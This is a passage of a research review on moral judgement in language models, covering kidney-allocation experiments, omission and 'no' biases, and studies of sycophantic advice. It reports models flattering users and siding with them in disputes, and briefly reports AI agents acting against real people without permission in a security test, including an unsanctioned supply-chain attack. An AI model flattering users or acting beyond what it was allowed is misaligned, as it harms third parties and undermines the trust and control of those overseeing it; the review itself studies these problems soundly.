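| not being selected? | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 | 3.37 |

On average, people and models assigned almost the same responsibility for the habit. Both assigned less for the disease and even less for the lost kidney. With reasoning, the models matched people on all three questions, but without it they assigned somewhat less responsibility than people did for the disease and the lost kidney.

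The match on the habit is less impressive because few respondents would deny that an adult is responsible for smoking. The match also depended on the format. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, the models' average for the habit fell by 0.39 points, to about 4.0.

The patients who gave up the habit provide better evidence that models and people judge alike. Quitting lowered people's ratings by only 0.08 points for the habit, but by 0.33 for the organ failure and 0.79 for not being selected. The models' ratings fell by 0.11, 0.46 and 0.89. Quitting can't undo years of smoking, but both people and models agreed less strongly that B alone was to blame for not receiving the kidney when B had quit.

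### Who gets the kidney

In another version of the story, respondents choose whether to give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide randomly. B has given up the habit, and B's doctor expects B not to relapse, and to recover as well and live as long as A, so B's past is the only difference between the patients. Respondents also rate, on a seven-point scale, the statements that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's habit, that B was responsible for the habit, that B was responsible for the kidney failure, and that it is B's own fault if A gets the kidney because of the habit.

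In the earlier study, 445 people gave the kidney to A in 67.6 per cent of their choices and to B in 3.2 per cent, and left the other 29 per cent to chance. Models chose A in 9.4 per cent of their answers in reasoning mode and in 24.7 per cent without it. Most configurations nearly always left the decision to chance. The models also agreed more strongly than people that it would be unfair to base the decision on B's habit (5.6 against 3.9). Hosseini and colleagues call this the judgement-consequence gap, because the models hold B responsible but usually don't favour A for the kidney as a result.

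Two models differed from the others, but neither quite matched people's answers. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A and never decided randomly. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human split, but it gave the kidney to B about one time in five.

The experiment's format explains part of the gap. In the main experiment, each model judged many versions of the story in one conversation, and its earlier answers seem to have made it more likely to keep deciding randomly. When the question about the kidney was asked on its own, the share of random choices fell from 83 to 64 per cent, which is still more than twice the human share.

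The results were similar for a costly lung cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life, and for hip replacements. In the hip story, smoking doesn't cause the joint disease but makes infections and slow healing more likely after the operation. The models rated the smoker far less responsible for the disease than in the kidney story (1.75 against 3.77 out of 5). Even so, they chose the non-smoker slightly more often than in the kidney story (23 per cent of answers against 16 per cent), although this difference could be due to chance.

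Much of it came from one configuration, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. It decided randomly every time for the kidney and the cancer drug but chose the non-smoker in 85 per cent of its answers about the hip. It may have chosen the non-smoker because the operation was more likely to go well, which doesn't involve blaming anyone.

### What the patients knew

The story also had versions in which A and B had known about the risk to their kidneys, had not known but could easily have found out, or had no easy way to find out. The models treated patients who knew and patients who could easily have found out much the same. The table compares patients who knew with patients who had no easy way to find out.

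| | People: B knew | People: B had no access | Models: B knew | Models: B had no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair to go by the habit | 3.81 | 3.96 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| Responsible for the habit | 5.95 | 5.93 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| Responsible for the kidney failure | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Own fault | 5.17 | 4.57 | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Kidney goes to A | 71% | 62% | 24% | 8% |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models take access to knowledge into account and people do not, which overstates the contrast. People in the earlier study found B reliably less at fault when B had not known the risk, and they gave the kidney to A less often when B had no easy way to find out. The effects were just much smaller than in the models. For fault, the difference was 0.6 points among people and 2.4 among models. (Models without reasoning also changed their choices more than the table shows. Their share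 for A fell from 37.4 to 12.6 per cent in the paper's main text, and from 30.6 to 10.3 per cent in its appendix.)

Averaged over all three levels of knowledge, the models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.89 and people rated it at 5.17, so the two groups did not really agree about responsibility in this story. The columns for patients who knew the risk give the clearest test of the judgement-consequence gap, because the two groups' ratings were much closer there, and the models held B slightly more responsible for the habit than people did. Yet the models still chose A only about a third as often as people did. Disagreement about responsibility therefore can't explain most of the difference in who gets the kidney, though disagreement about fault might explain some of it.

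A model that excuses patients who could not have known the risk will be more lenient towards patients from communities where health information is poor. Hosseini and colleagues point out that this leniency could be a proper allowance for disadvantage, or it could introduce a factor irrelevant to who needs a kidney now.

#### Bad advice from a person or an AI

In three further versions, A and B had heard that the habit posed no risk to their kidneys. The source of this false advice was an unnamed third party in one version, another person in the second and an AI agent in the third. Only the models judged these versions. They treated a patient who had received false advice much like one with no access to the facts. Average ratings for the three sources differed by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on the seven-point scale.

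Hosseini and colleagues warn that a model that readily excuses patients misled by an AI may end up covering for another system's errors. But all the questions were about the patient, not how much the adviser was to blame, so the models may still judge an AI adviser differently from a human one.

### "Responsible" and "at fault"

When A had already received the kidney, the models rated whether B was *responsible* for not being selected. When they chose who got it, they rated whether the loss would be B's own *fault*. Hosseini and colleagues report that the models resisted the word "fault" while people did not, and they relate this to Malle's separation of cause from blame. Because one scale had five points and the other seven, a comparison requires converting both to run from 0 to 1:

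converted rating = (rating − 1) / (number of points on the scale − 1)

On this scale, the models averaged 0.59 for responsibility and 0.32 for fault, while people averaged 0.64 for both. Using the word "fault" instead of "responsibility" seems to have strongly affected the models' ratings.

The stories also differed in other ways. In the version about fault, B had always given up the habit, and in a third of cases B had no easy way of knowing the risk, which lowered the models' ratings a great deal. A fairer comparison includes only patients who had given up the habit and, for fault, only those who had known the risk. In that comparison, the models average 0.48 for responsibility and 0.47 for fault, while people average 0.54 and 0.70. People and models still differ more about fault than about responsibility, but it is no longer clear that the word made the models more lenient. Researchers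 could test this by changing only that word within one story.

### What reasoning changed

Many of the earlier differences between people and models, such as those in the box-lifting game, came from models that had to answer immediately. More reasoning might have removed them. We can check this in the kidney case, where seven models answered both immediately and after reasoning.

With reasoning, these models' ratings of responsibility rose by 0.36 points for the disease and 0.56 for the lost kidney on the five-point scale, which brought them closer to people's ratings. But the models also decided randomly more often, in 88.0 per cent of answers compared with 81.5 per cent without reasoning, which made their decisions less like people's.

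Hosseini and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap. The evidence for a change in choices is weak, because the change came mainly from two models. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of A answers fell from 32.8 to 1.7 per cent, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9 to 46.1 per cent. The other five models hardly ever chose A with or without reasoning, so their shares could not fall much. Still, reasoning clearly did not move the models towards the human choice.

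In 450 new trials, Hosseini and colleagues also examined what five of the models wrote while deciding. In 279 of these, the model rated B highly responsible and still decided randomly. In 97 per cent of those cases, the model acknowledged B's responsibility in its text and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment. The percentage is rough because a keyword search sorted most of the responses, and because two GPT models supplied explanations written for a reader instead of their private reasoning. Such text may also not reveal what produced the choice, but it makes it unlikely that the models overlooked B's past.

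### Desert and equal treatment

A person or model can hold B responsible and then decide randomly without contradiction. Whether responsibility should affect the choice depends on a further moral view, and two such views fit the answers of most people and most models.

On the desert-based view, only one patient can get the kidney and B took a risk that A avoided, so choosing at random makes A share the consequences of B's habit. Luck egalitarians reason similarly. Shaw explains in *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health* that they consider inequalities due purely to luck unjust, but think those reflecting responsible people's choices can be justifiable. Choosing A doesn't have to be a punishment, because B would still get the kidney if nobody else needed it. Someone who holds this view has to decide how free B's choice was, which is hard to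 establish for an addiction.

The equal-treatment view is based on what the patients need now. Both will probably die without the kidney and both would do equally well with it, so they have equal claims to it, and choosing at random respects those claims. Hosseini and colleagues connect this view with the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. The view also keeps doctors from judging their patients. *The ethics of making patients responsible* argues that giving lower priority to people who caused their own disease would require doctors to assign blame, which conflicts with the ethical basis of their relationship with patients. Someone who holds this view has to explain to A why years of avoiding the risk make no difference to who gets the kidney.

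Shaw reports that patients in Britain's National Health Service increasingly face restrictions on treatment because of certain unhealthy behaviours, but medical practice doesn't settle whether a judgement of responsibility changes who bears the cost.

The results are hard to explain fully by saying that models have absorbed human patterns of blame. The models' ratings responded to quitting as people's do, but unlike people, the models did not let responsibility affect who bears the cost. Fine-tuning may have taught them to avoid anything that looks like discrimination between patients. Hosseini and colleagues consider this plausible but doubt that it explains everything, because the models also defended equal treatment as fair.

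The gap may not extend to other kinds of burden. In law, someone responsible for a harm often has to pay for it. Hosseini and colleagues leave legal cases for future work, but a model that won't deny B a kidney for smoking might readily answer that a careless hospital should compensate the woman who received an overdose, since she is the person it harmed.

### The study in which models rarely flipped a coin

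The models' preference for chance is surprising because some of the same researchers had earlier found the opposite. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) presented 14 pairs of patients to older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The patients in each pair differed in age, how much they drank before the diagnosis, how many relatives depended on them, or several of these. In one experiment, respondents could flip a coin instead of choosing. People did so for nearly every pair, but the models seldom did. Most models still usually chose a patient when the coin flip was replaced with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

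Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to how the patients varied. Patients in the earlier study differed in ways that many people accept as reasons for giving someone priority, such as age, while those in the new study differed only in culpability.

The name of the third option doesn't explain the difference. Hosseini and colleagues tried four names for it with five of the newer models. The models picked "decide randomly" in 79.3 per cent of answers, "leave it to chance" in 77.8 per cent, "flip a coin" in 73.5 per cent and "decline to choose" in 59.1 per cent. So the models were more willing to give the patients equal chances than to stay out of the decision.

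In the closest comparison, the earlier pairs who differed only in drinking, the models generally chose the lighter drinker, as people did. In another experiment, where patients had either one drink a month or five a day, many models gave drinking more weight than age, while people gave age more weight. Models therefore don't generally avoid counting drinking against a patient.

The doctor's assurance may explain why their answers changed. Without it, a respondent can take heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant is more likely to fail. The assurance rules out that reason, so drinking matters only if B deserves to lose out because of it. If this explanation is right, the models count a bad habit against a patient when it predicts a worse outcome, but not as a reason to penalize past behaviour. That would also fit Claude Haiku's answers about the hip. However, Llama 3.3 70B is the only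 model in both studies, so differences in training could also have contributed. Nobody has yet given the same models the same pair of patients with and without the doctor's assurance.

Training can change how often a model leaves a decision to chance. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people. None of the models had flipped a coin before, and all of them did so fairly often afterwards, but usually not in the same cases as people. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped a coin.

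### What models call right and what they do

A model that chooses between two imaginary patients is still answering a question. To find out whether a model's moral judgements guide what it does, researchers have to compare them with something closer to an action.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) partly addresses this question. The researchers gave six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, scenarios in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a close relative of the witness, and the crime ranges from minor to critical. An assault, for example, could be a shove in a hallway or a beating that puts someone in hospital. Each of the 1,296 prompts ended with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?"

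On average, the models answered yes more than 90 per cent of the time when asked whether it is right to report the culprit and whether they would do so themselves, but only about half the time when asked whether people do. Their answers about people depended heavily on how close the witness was to the culprit, and they often mentioned loyalty in their reasons. For a serious burglary committed by a best friend, o3-mini answered that it is right to report it but that people don't.

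The models' stated choices followed their view of what is right, much as their random choices about the kidney followed their view of what is fair. This may only mean that they answered "Is it right?" and "Do you?" as if they were the same question. A model has no best friend to lose, so the second question adds no personal stake that could change the answer. It is also unclear how well the models predicted what people would do, because the four annotators who judged 80 of the scenarios decided whether someone should report the crime, not whether people would.

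*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested language models on stories from research on moral dumbfounding, in which people condemn a taboo act although it harms nobody. GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged such acts much as people do, if slightly more leniently. Their ratings of how wrong an act was tracked their ratings of how bothersome it was, not how harmful. When GPT-5 worked as an agent that could carry out requests, it consistently condemned the acts but frequently assisted users who asked for help with them. It always refused in a comparison case in which the user's intentions were openly malicious.

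The study treats this as a failure to turn moral evaluation into action. But an assistant can disapprove of a private act and still think the user is entitled to do it, as a librarian might lend a book she finds disgusting. GPT-5's refusals in the malicious case suggest that it refuses because of intended harm rather than disapproval alone. A harder test would use requests that would harm someone but show no sign of malice. If GPT-5 condemned those acts and helped anyway, its help could not be defended in the same way as the librarian's.

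An agent can also do things that nobody asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July cybersecurity test in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. The test had open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation into why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on).

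## What the findings mean for models that give moral advice

In most experiments so far, models judged strangers, but people who ask a chatbot for moral advice are usually involved in the situation they describe. They tell it from their own side, and may decide whether to apologise or report a colleague partly because of the answer. A verdict that depends on who is asking or how they phrase the question could therefore do real damage.

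### When one of the parties is asking

In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton tested whether models favour the person who brings them a dispute. They used real arguments between Wikipedia editors. Crowdworkers had marked only the last comment in each argument as a personal attack. Four models read the arguments and answered three questions about each. In some versions, the only change was that "Me" replaced one editor's username, both next to that editor's comments and in the list of possible answers.

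The table shows how often the models recognised the attack, named the right attacker, and picked the attacker as the person whose behaviour was more problematic.

| Question | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a personal attack? | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Who made it? | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |

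When the attacker was called "Me" instead of by a username, models noticed attacks about as often but blamed the attacker 8.2 percentage points less often. When models read only the argument leading up to the attack, the rate fell by 9.9 points, from 48.2 to 38.3 per cent. Random guessing would have given 36.1 per cent. In cases where a model had recognised the attack, it blamed the attacker 67.7 per cent of the time under a username and 57.7 per cent as "Me", so missed attacks don't explain the drop.

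The averages don't show how much the models differed. When the attack was visible, blame for the attacker fell by 19.6 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 18.2 in Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 3.1 in Mistral 7B and 2.1 in GPT-4.1 mini.

Farzi and colleagues relate the effect to sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with or flatter the person it is talking to. Some models may instead simply avoid the answer "Me", which in a list of options could even refer to the model itself. Llama's results fit this explanation fairly well. Its accuracy on the factual question of who made the attack fell by 24.1 points, more than its blame did, although a model could excuse the user and still name the right person. When an innocent editor was "Me", models' accuracy in naming the attacker rose by 13.1 points in arguments between two people, where avoiding "Me" is enough to reach the right answer, but the gain vanished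 in arguments between six. Keeping all the usernames and having the user write "I'm Jros83" would show how much of the effect comes from using "Me" as an answer option.

#### The user's job

In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) studied users who take no side. Each simulated user sent four messages about work in one of twenty jobs, such as judge, teacher or debt collector, and named the job only once. The user then asked for a quick rating, from 0 to 100, of how wrong a single act was. The ten acts included killing, cheating and breaking the law. They repeated every combination 30 times, for a total of 12,000 conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, neither of which used a reasoning mode.

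GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law differed by up to 36 points between jobs, and Gemini's by up to 22. Both models tended to rate it more harshly for debt collectors and repossession agents and more leniently for community organisers. For judges and several other jobs that involve enforcing rules, GPT-4.1 mini rated breaking the law as worse than killing.

The study also reports how much of the variation in the ratings comes from the job:

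η² = variation between jobs / (variation between jobs + variation within jobs)

The job accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of deception. Like effect sizes, such percentages can look large merely because a model's answers vary little. For example, the job accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in Gemini's ratings of killing, even though those ratings stayed within about half a point of 99.5.

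Some of these shifts may be reasonable. "Breaking the law" could mean jaywalking or fraud, and a model may fill in the missing details from the conversation. GPT-4.1 mini rated cheating as most wrong when the user was a casino pit boss, perhaps because it interpreted "cheating" as cheating at cards. Ratings of a fully described act would show whether the user's job changes the standard a model applies or only how it interprets the act. Fourie and colleagues could not compare the ratings with those for a user with no profession, because in pilot tests the models inferred one even after a neutral conversation.

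### Doing nothing and saying "no"

The wording of a question can matter as much as who asks it. People tend to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a stronger omission bias in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 than in people.

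The first study compared the models with 285 Americans on 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to permit assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models favoured inaction in the dilemmas more than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in an unpleasant job that helps many people.

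A second study, with 474 people, rephrased the dilemmas and found that models also lean towards answering "no". For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call, even though the two answers recommend opposite things. A third study, with 491 people, found both tendencies again in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. In that study, rewording the question this way shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also found that models lean towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing.

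Fine-tuning seems to cause both biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a fourth study, which compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on answers from psychology experiments. The pretrained model's answers may be too arbitrary to show any bias, a concern that also applies to the evidence that fine-tuning produces the Knobe effect. Centaur is more informative because it had learned to answer such questions and still lacked the two biases. The cause is therefore probably something specific to training a chatbot, not further training in general.

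#### Taking the "no" apart

A model that answers "no" too often could be biased toward the word itself, toward its position in the prompt, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these three biases in ten much newer models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million answers.

Each dilemma offers two courses of action. Let p₁ be how often the model supports one of them when supporting it takes a "yes" ("Do you approve?"), and p₂ how often when it takes a "no" ("Do you oppose?"):

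gap = p₁ − p₂

A consistent model has a gap of 0, and one that always answers "no" has a gap of −1. Printing the options in both orders then splits the gap in two:

word effect = (gap with "yes" first + gap with "no" first) / 2

position effect = (gap with "yes" first − gap with "no" first) / 2

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased towards the word "no" and, less strongly, towards whichever option came last. Its gap was −0.91 when "yes" came first, the sum of a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21. These effects imply a gap of −0.49 when "no" came first. Reasoning moved its gap 0.70 towards zero.

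With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased by this measure, with a gap of −0.08 that could be due to chance. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B and varied which letter stood for which answer. Luna now leaned towards whichever letter meant "yes", by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Presumably, its tendency to agree and its tendency to avoid the word "yes" had cancelled out in the ordinary format. More reasoning reduced the lean to 0.22. Newer models therefore haven't simply lost the old bias, and some now err in the other direction.

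People who chat with a model rarely ask for a one-word answer, which helps. When models stated their decision in their own words, they chose one of the two courses in 97.5 per cent of responses, and these decisions agreed well with their numerical ratings of each course (median correlation 0.87). Someone who describes two options and asks which is better will probably avoid most of the problem. But Huang's prompt always set out both courses, and a worried user is more likely to ask about only one, as in "Would it be wrong to leave?"

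#### OMIT and the injured deer

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) studied inaction again in *OMIT the Action*, using 218 dilemmas. The earlier study had used 13, most of which set good consequences against moral rules. Each OMIT dilemma has two versions that swap what happens if nobody intervenes. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

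| Have the friend kill the deer? | Stop the friend? | What the answers amount to |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Omission bias: the deer lives in one version and dies in the other |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias: the outcomes also differ |
| Yes | No | A consistent preference for killing the deer |
| No | Yes | A consistent preference for leaving it alive |

To find hard cases, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer 657 pairs of questions as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a follower of Kant. They kept a dilemma only if at least two of the philosophers consistently preferred opposite outcomes.

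Eight models then answered without giving explanations. On average, they answered "no" to both questions for 30 per cent of the dilemmas. The rate ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, fell from 49 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 11 per cent at 70 billion. Gemini's low figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model answered "yes" to both questions 23 per cent of the time.

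Five further models, most of them newer, gave these results:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

These rates apply to dilemmas chosen because they were contested. On a random sample of all 657 dilemmas, the same five models answered "no" to both questions 7.5 per cent of the time on average, less than half their rate on the contested dilemmas. OMIT also has no human participants, so it can't show whether models are worse than people.

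OMIT also can't distinguish omission bias from a bias towards the word "no", because doing nothing always means answering "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 may well have the second bias, since it leaned strongly towards "no" in Huang's experiment. Cheung and colleagues reported the two biases separately, and OMIT could do the same by adding a third version of the question. If the friend is about to act and the driver is asked "Will you let your friend go ahead?", doing nothing means answering "yes", so the two biases would lead to different answers.

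Two "no" answers aren't always a mistake, either. Many people think that asking someone to kill differs morally from not interfering, and a friend who has already decided may know something the driver doesn't. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't show whether action or inaction is better. Inconsistent answers are harder to excuse in their medical example, where a model might advise a patient to go ahead with surgery that is already scheduled but advise against scheduling the same surgery if it isn't. An existing appointment may suggest that a doctor recommended the operation, but it adds little if the model already knows the patient's condition and the risks.

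#### Four attempts at a remedy

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt on the eight original models. The table gives the averages.

| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Give an answer, argue against it, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
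| Give an answer, imagine the reversed situation, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Two of the remedies helped, but only about half of the apparent improvement was a gain in consistency. Thinking step by step cut double "no" answers by 16 percentage points but raised consistent answers by only 8. The other 8 points became double "yes" answers, which are just as inconsistent. Llama 3.1 70B's consistency, however, fell from 84 to 75 per cent with step-by-step thinking.

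Stating a principle first might be the better remedy for most models. Its average is worse because of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose double "no" answers rose from 49 to 90 per cent. Without that model, the two helpful remedies each average about 11 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for immediate answers.

The worst remedy is the most surprising, because it asked the model to consider the situation that would expose its inconsistency. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 6 to 68 per cent. Both harmful remedies began with a tentative answer, so Lee and colleagues suspect that a model which starts this way then produces reasons to support that answer. Users who ask for a verdict first and reasons afterwards may cause the same problem.

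### What agreeable advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models side with users and how this affects them. They tested 11 leading models on everyday requests for advice, accounts of moral transgressions and explicitly harmful scenarios. The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This figure is relative, so if people had affirmed 40 actions out of 100, the models would have affirmed about 60.

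The models affirmed the poster in 51 per cent of "Am I the Asshole" posts where Redditors had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The Decoder describes one case in which someone found no bins in a park, hung their rubbish on a tree and asked whether that was all right. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered "No", meaning that the poster had done nothing wrong, and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

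That answer shows how a bias towards "no" can combine with a bias towards pleasing the user. On this forum "no" is the verdict that clears the poster, so a model that leans towards "no" will look sycophantic there even if it has no tendency to please. Asking "Was I right to do it?" would distinguish the two biases. The comparison with Redditors is also limited because they are strangers with no reason to be gentle, and a friend might have affirmed the poster more often. Not all models lean the same way, since some of the seven older models that judged Reddit quarrels blamed posters far more than Redditors did.

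In three preregistered experiments, 2,405 participants either imagined themselves in a conflict or discussed a real one of their own with a model. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, they were less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship, and more convinced that they had been right. They also trusted and preferred the sycophantic model. The results held whether participants believed the reply came from an AI or a person, and after controlling for style, demographics and experience with AI.

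Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, so how many apologies people actually withhold is still unknown. Greater confidence also does no harm to users who were in the right. But other users adopt the model's lenient view of their responsibility, which harms the other person in the conflict, who never spoke to the model.

### How long a change of moral outlook lasts

A model can also influence how people reason about right and wrong in general. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another to argue from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions, averaging about two and a half exchanges, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

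The dilemmas came in two kinds. In ten of them, a harmful act would produce a better overall outcome, so rules and consequences pointed in different directions. In the other ten, the harm wasn't worth it, and both gave reasons to reject it. Researchers can use the difference to estimate two separate inclinations. If R₁ is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the harm isn't worth it, and R₂ the share when it is:

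concern for consequences = R₁ − R₂

concern for rules = R₂ / (1 − concern for consequences)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and five of the ten beneficial ones scores 0.4 for consequences (0.9 − 0.5) and 0.83 for rules (0.5 / (1 − 0.4)).

Before the conversations, the two groups had nearly the same scores. Afterwards, each group had moved towards the outlook of its model. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

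| | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Concern for consequences | 0.98 | 0.73 |

More than half of the difference in concern for rules and about three quarters of the difference in concern for consequences remained after two weeks. Only the decline in concern for rules was statistically reliable.

Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. That conclusion may be too strong, because participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time and could have remembered the answers they gave after talking to the model. New dilemmas at the final stage would have been a better test. An ordinary assistant also doesn't argue for one moral theory through 20 dilemmas in a row.

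In the second experiment, with 274 Americans, the model did influence people beyond the dilemmas. After the conversations, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the model had not mentioned, including mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia, limits on gun ownership and the death penalty. People who had talked to the rule-based model cared more about rules, and this shift was associated with less willingness to vote for all 11 policies. The version that argued from consequences also changed people's outlook, but it did not move their views on the policies in any consistent direction.

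Lyu and colleagues suggest that the rule-based model made people wary of endorsing any change that might violate a moral value, which would be a kind of omission bias picked up from the model. It didn't simply make them more liberal or more conservative, because the 11 policies don't belong to one political side. The experiment tested only new policies, so asking the same people whether to *repeal* existing laws on vaccination or guns would show whether they had come to dislike change or only these particular measures.

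### Why people still rate the advice highly

However, there is evidence that people think well of models' moral advice. Maximilian Maier, who worked on the omission bias study, told Dolan about a study in which people rated a model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. In the hardest cases, the 153 readers in *A moral Turing test* also agreed more with justifications from two versions of GPT-3.5 than with those from 30 volunteers.

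A defender of the models can reasonably argue that readers' judgement of the advice deserves more trust than a bias test. Readers can assess an argument on its merits, and a professional ethicist is a demanding standard of comparison. Thirty volunteers writing a few lines for a survey are a much lower standard, but GPT-3.5 was also far weaker than current models.

Critics reply that readers may be rewarding style. Maier's own view is that models are good at answers that "superficially appear compelling". A fluent reply that acknowledges everyone's feelings can seem thoughtful whatever it recommends, and few volunteers write that well. This could plausibly explain the ratings, but neither study shows how much style affects them. Researchers could find out by swapping the prose styles of the ethicist's and the chatbot's answers, keeping each verdict and its reasons, and checking whether the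 ratings follow the style.

Style is a less convincing explanation for how models change users' intentions, because Cheng and colleagues still found the effects on intentions after controlling for style. People seem to have become less willing to make amends because the model approved of what they had done, whatever its tone.

Readers can rate a model's advice highly even when the model is biased. Readers in these studies judged answers one at a time, and an answer that recommends staying on the call can be sensible on its own. The bias is visible only when that answer is compared with the answer to the reversed question, which readers never saw.

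### What a user could notice

A user who looks for flattery can see it in a single conversation. One sign is that the reply praises the user's intentions before discussing what they did, as GPT-4o's did in the rubbish case. Other signs are that the model leaves out the other person's likely side of the story, reaches a firm verdict without asking about an obvious gap in the account, or changes its verdict when the user objects without offering a new fact. These signs are hard to notice in practice, though, because people like flattering replies.

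Users can't detect most of the other faults from a single answer. A debt collector who is told that breaking the law is very wrong can't tell that the model would have given a community organiser a milder answer. Someone who reads a reply that holds a patient responsible for a disease can't tell whether the same model would consider that responsibility when deciding who gets a kidney.

Users can check for some inconsistencies themselves by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel with two invented names, so that the model doesn't know which of them is asking. They can also ask whether to leave and, separately, whether to stay. These comparisons should reveal large inconsistencies, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to answer "no" when it didn't reason, but will usually miss smaller ones. An average drop of 8 points in blame leaves the verdict the same in most quarrels, so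 changing the names in one quarrel will probably not change the verdict, and the user may wrongly conclude that the model is impartial. The model will also still lack the facts that the user left out.

Developers can run thousands of such pairs, and Maier argues that they need to, because asking people how much they like a model's answers doesn't reveal these biases. If two roommates each describe the same quarrel to the same chatbot, it may tell each of them that they were in the right, and both may give its answer the highest rating.
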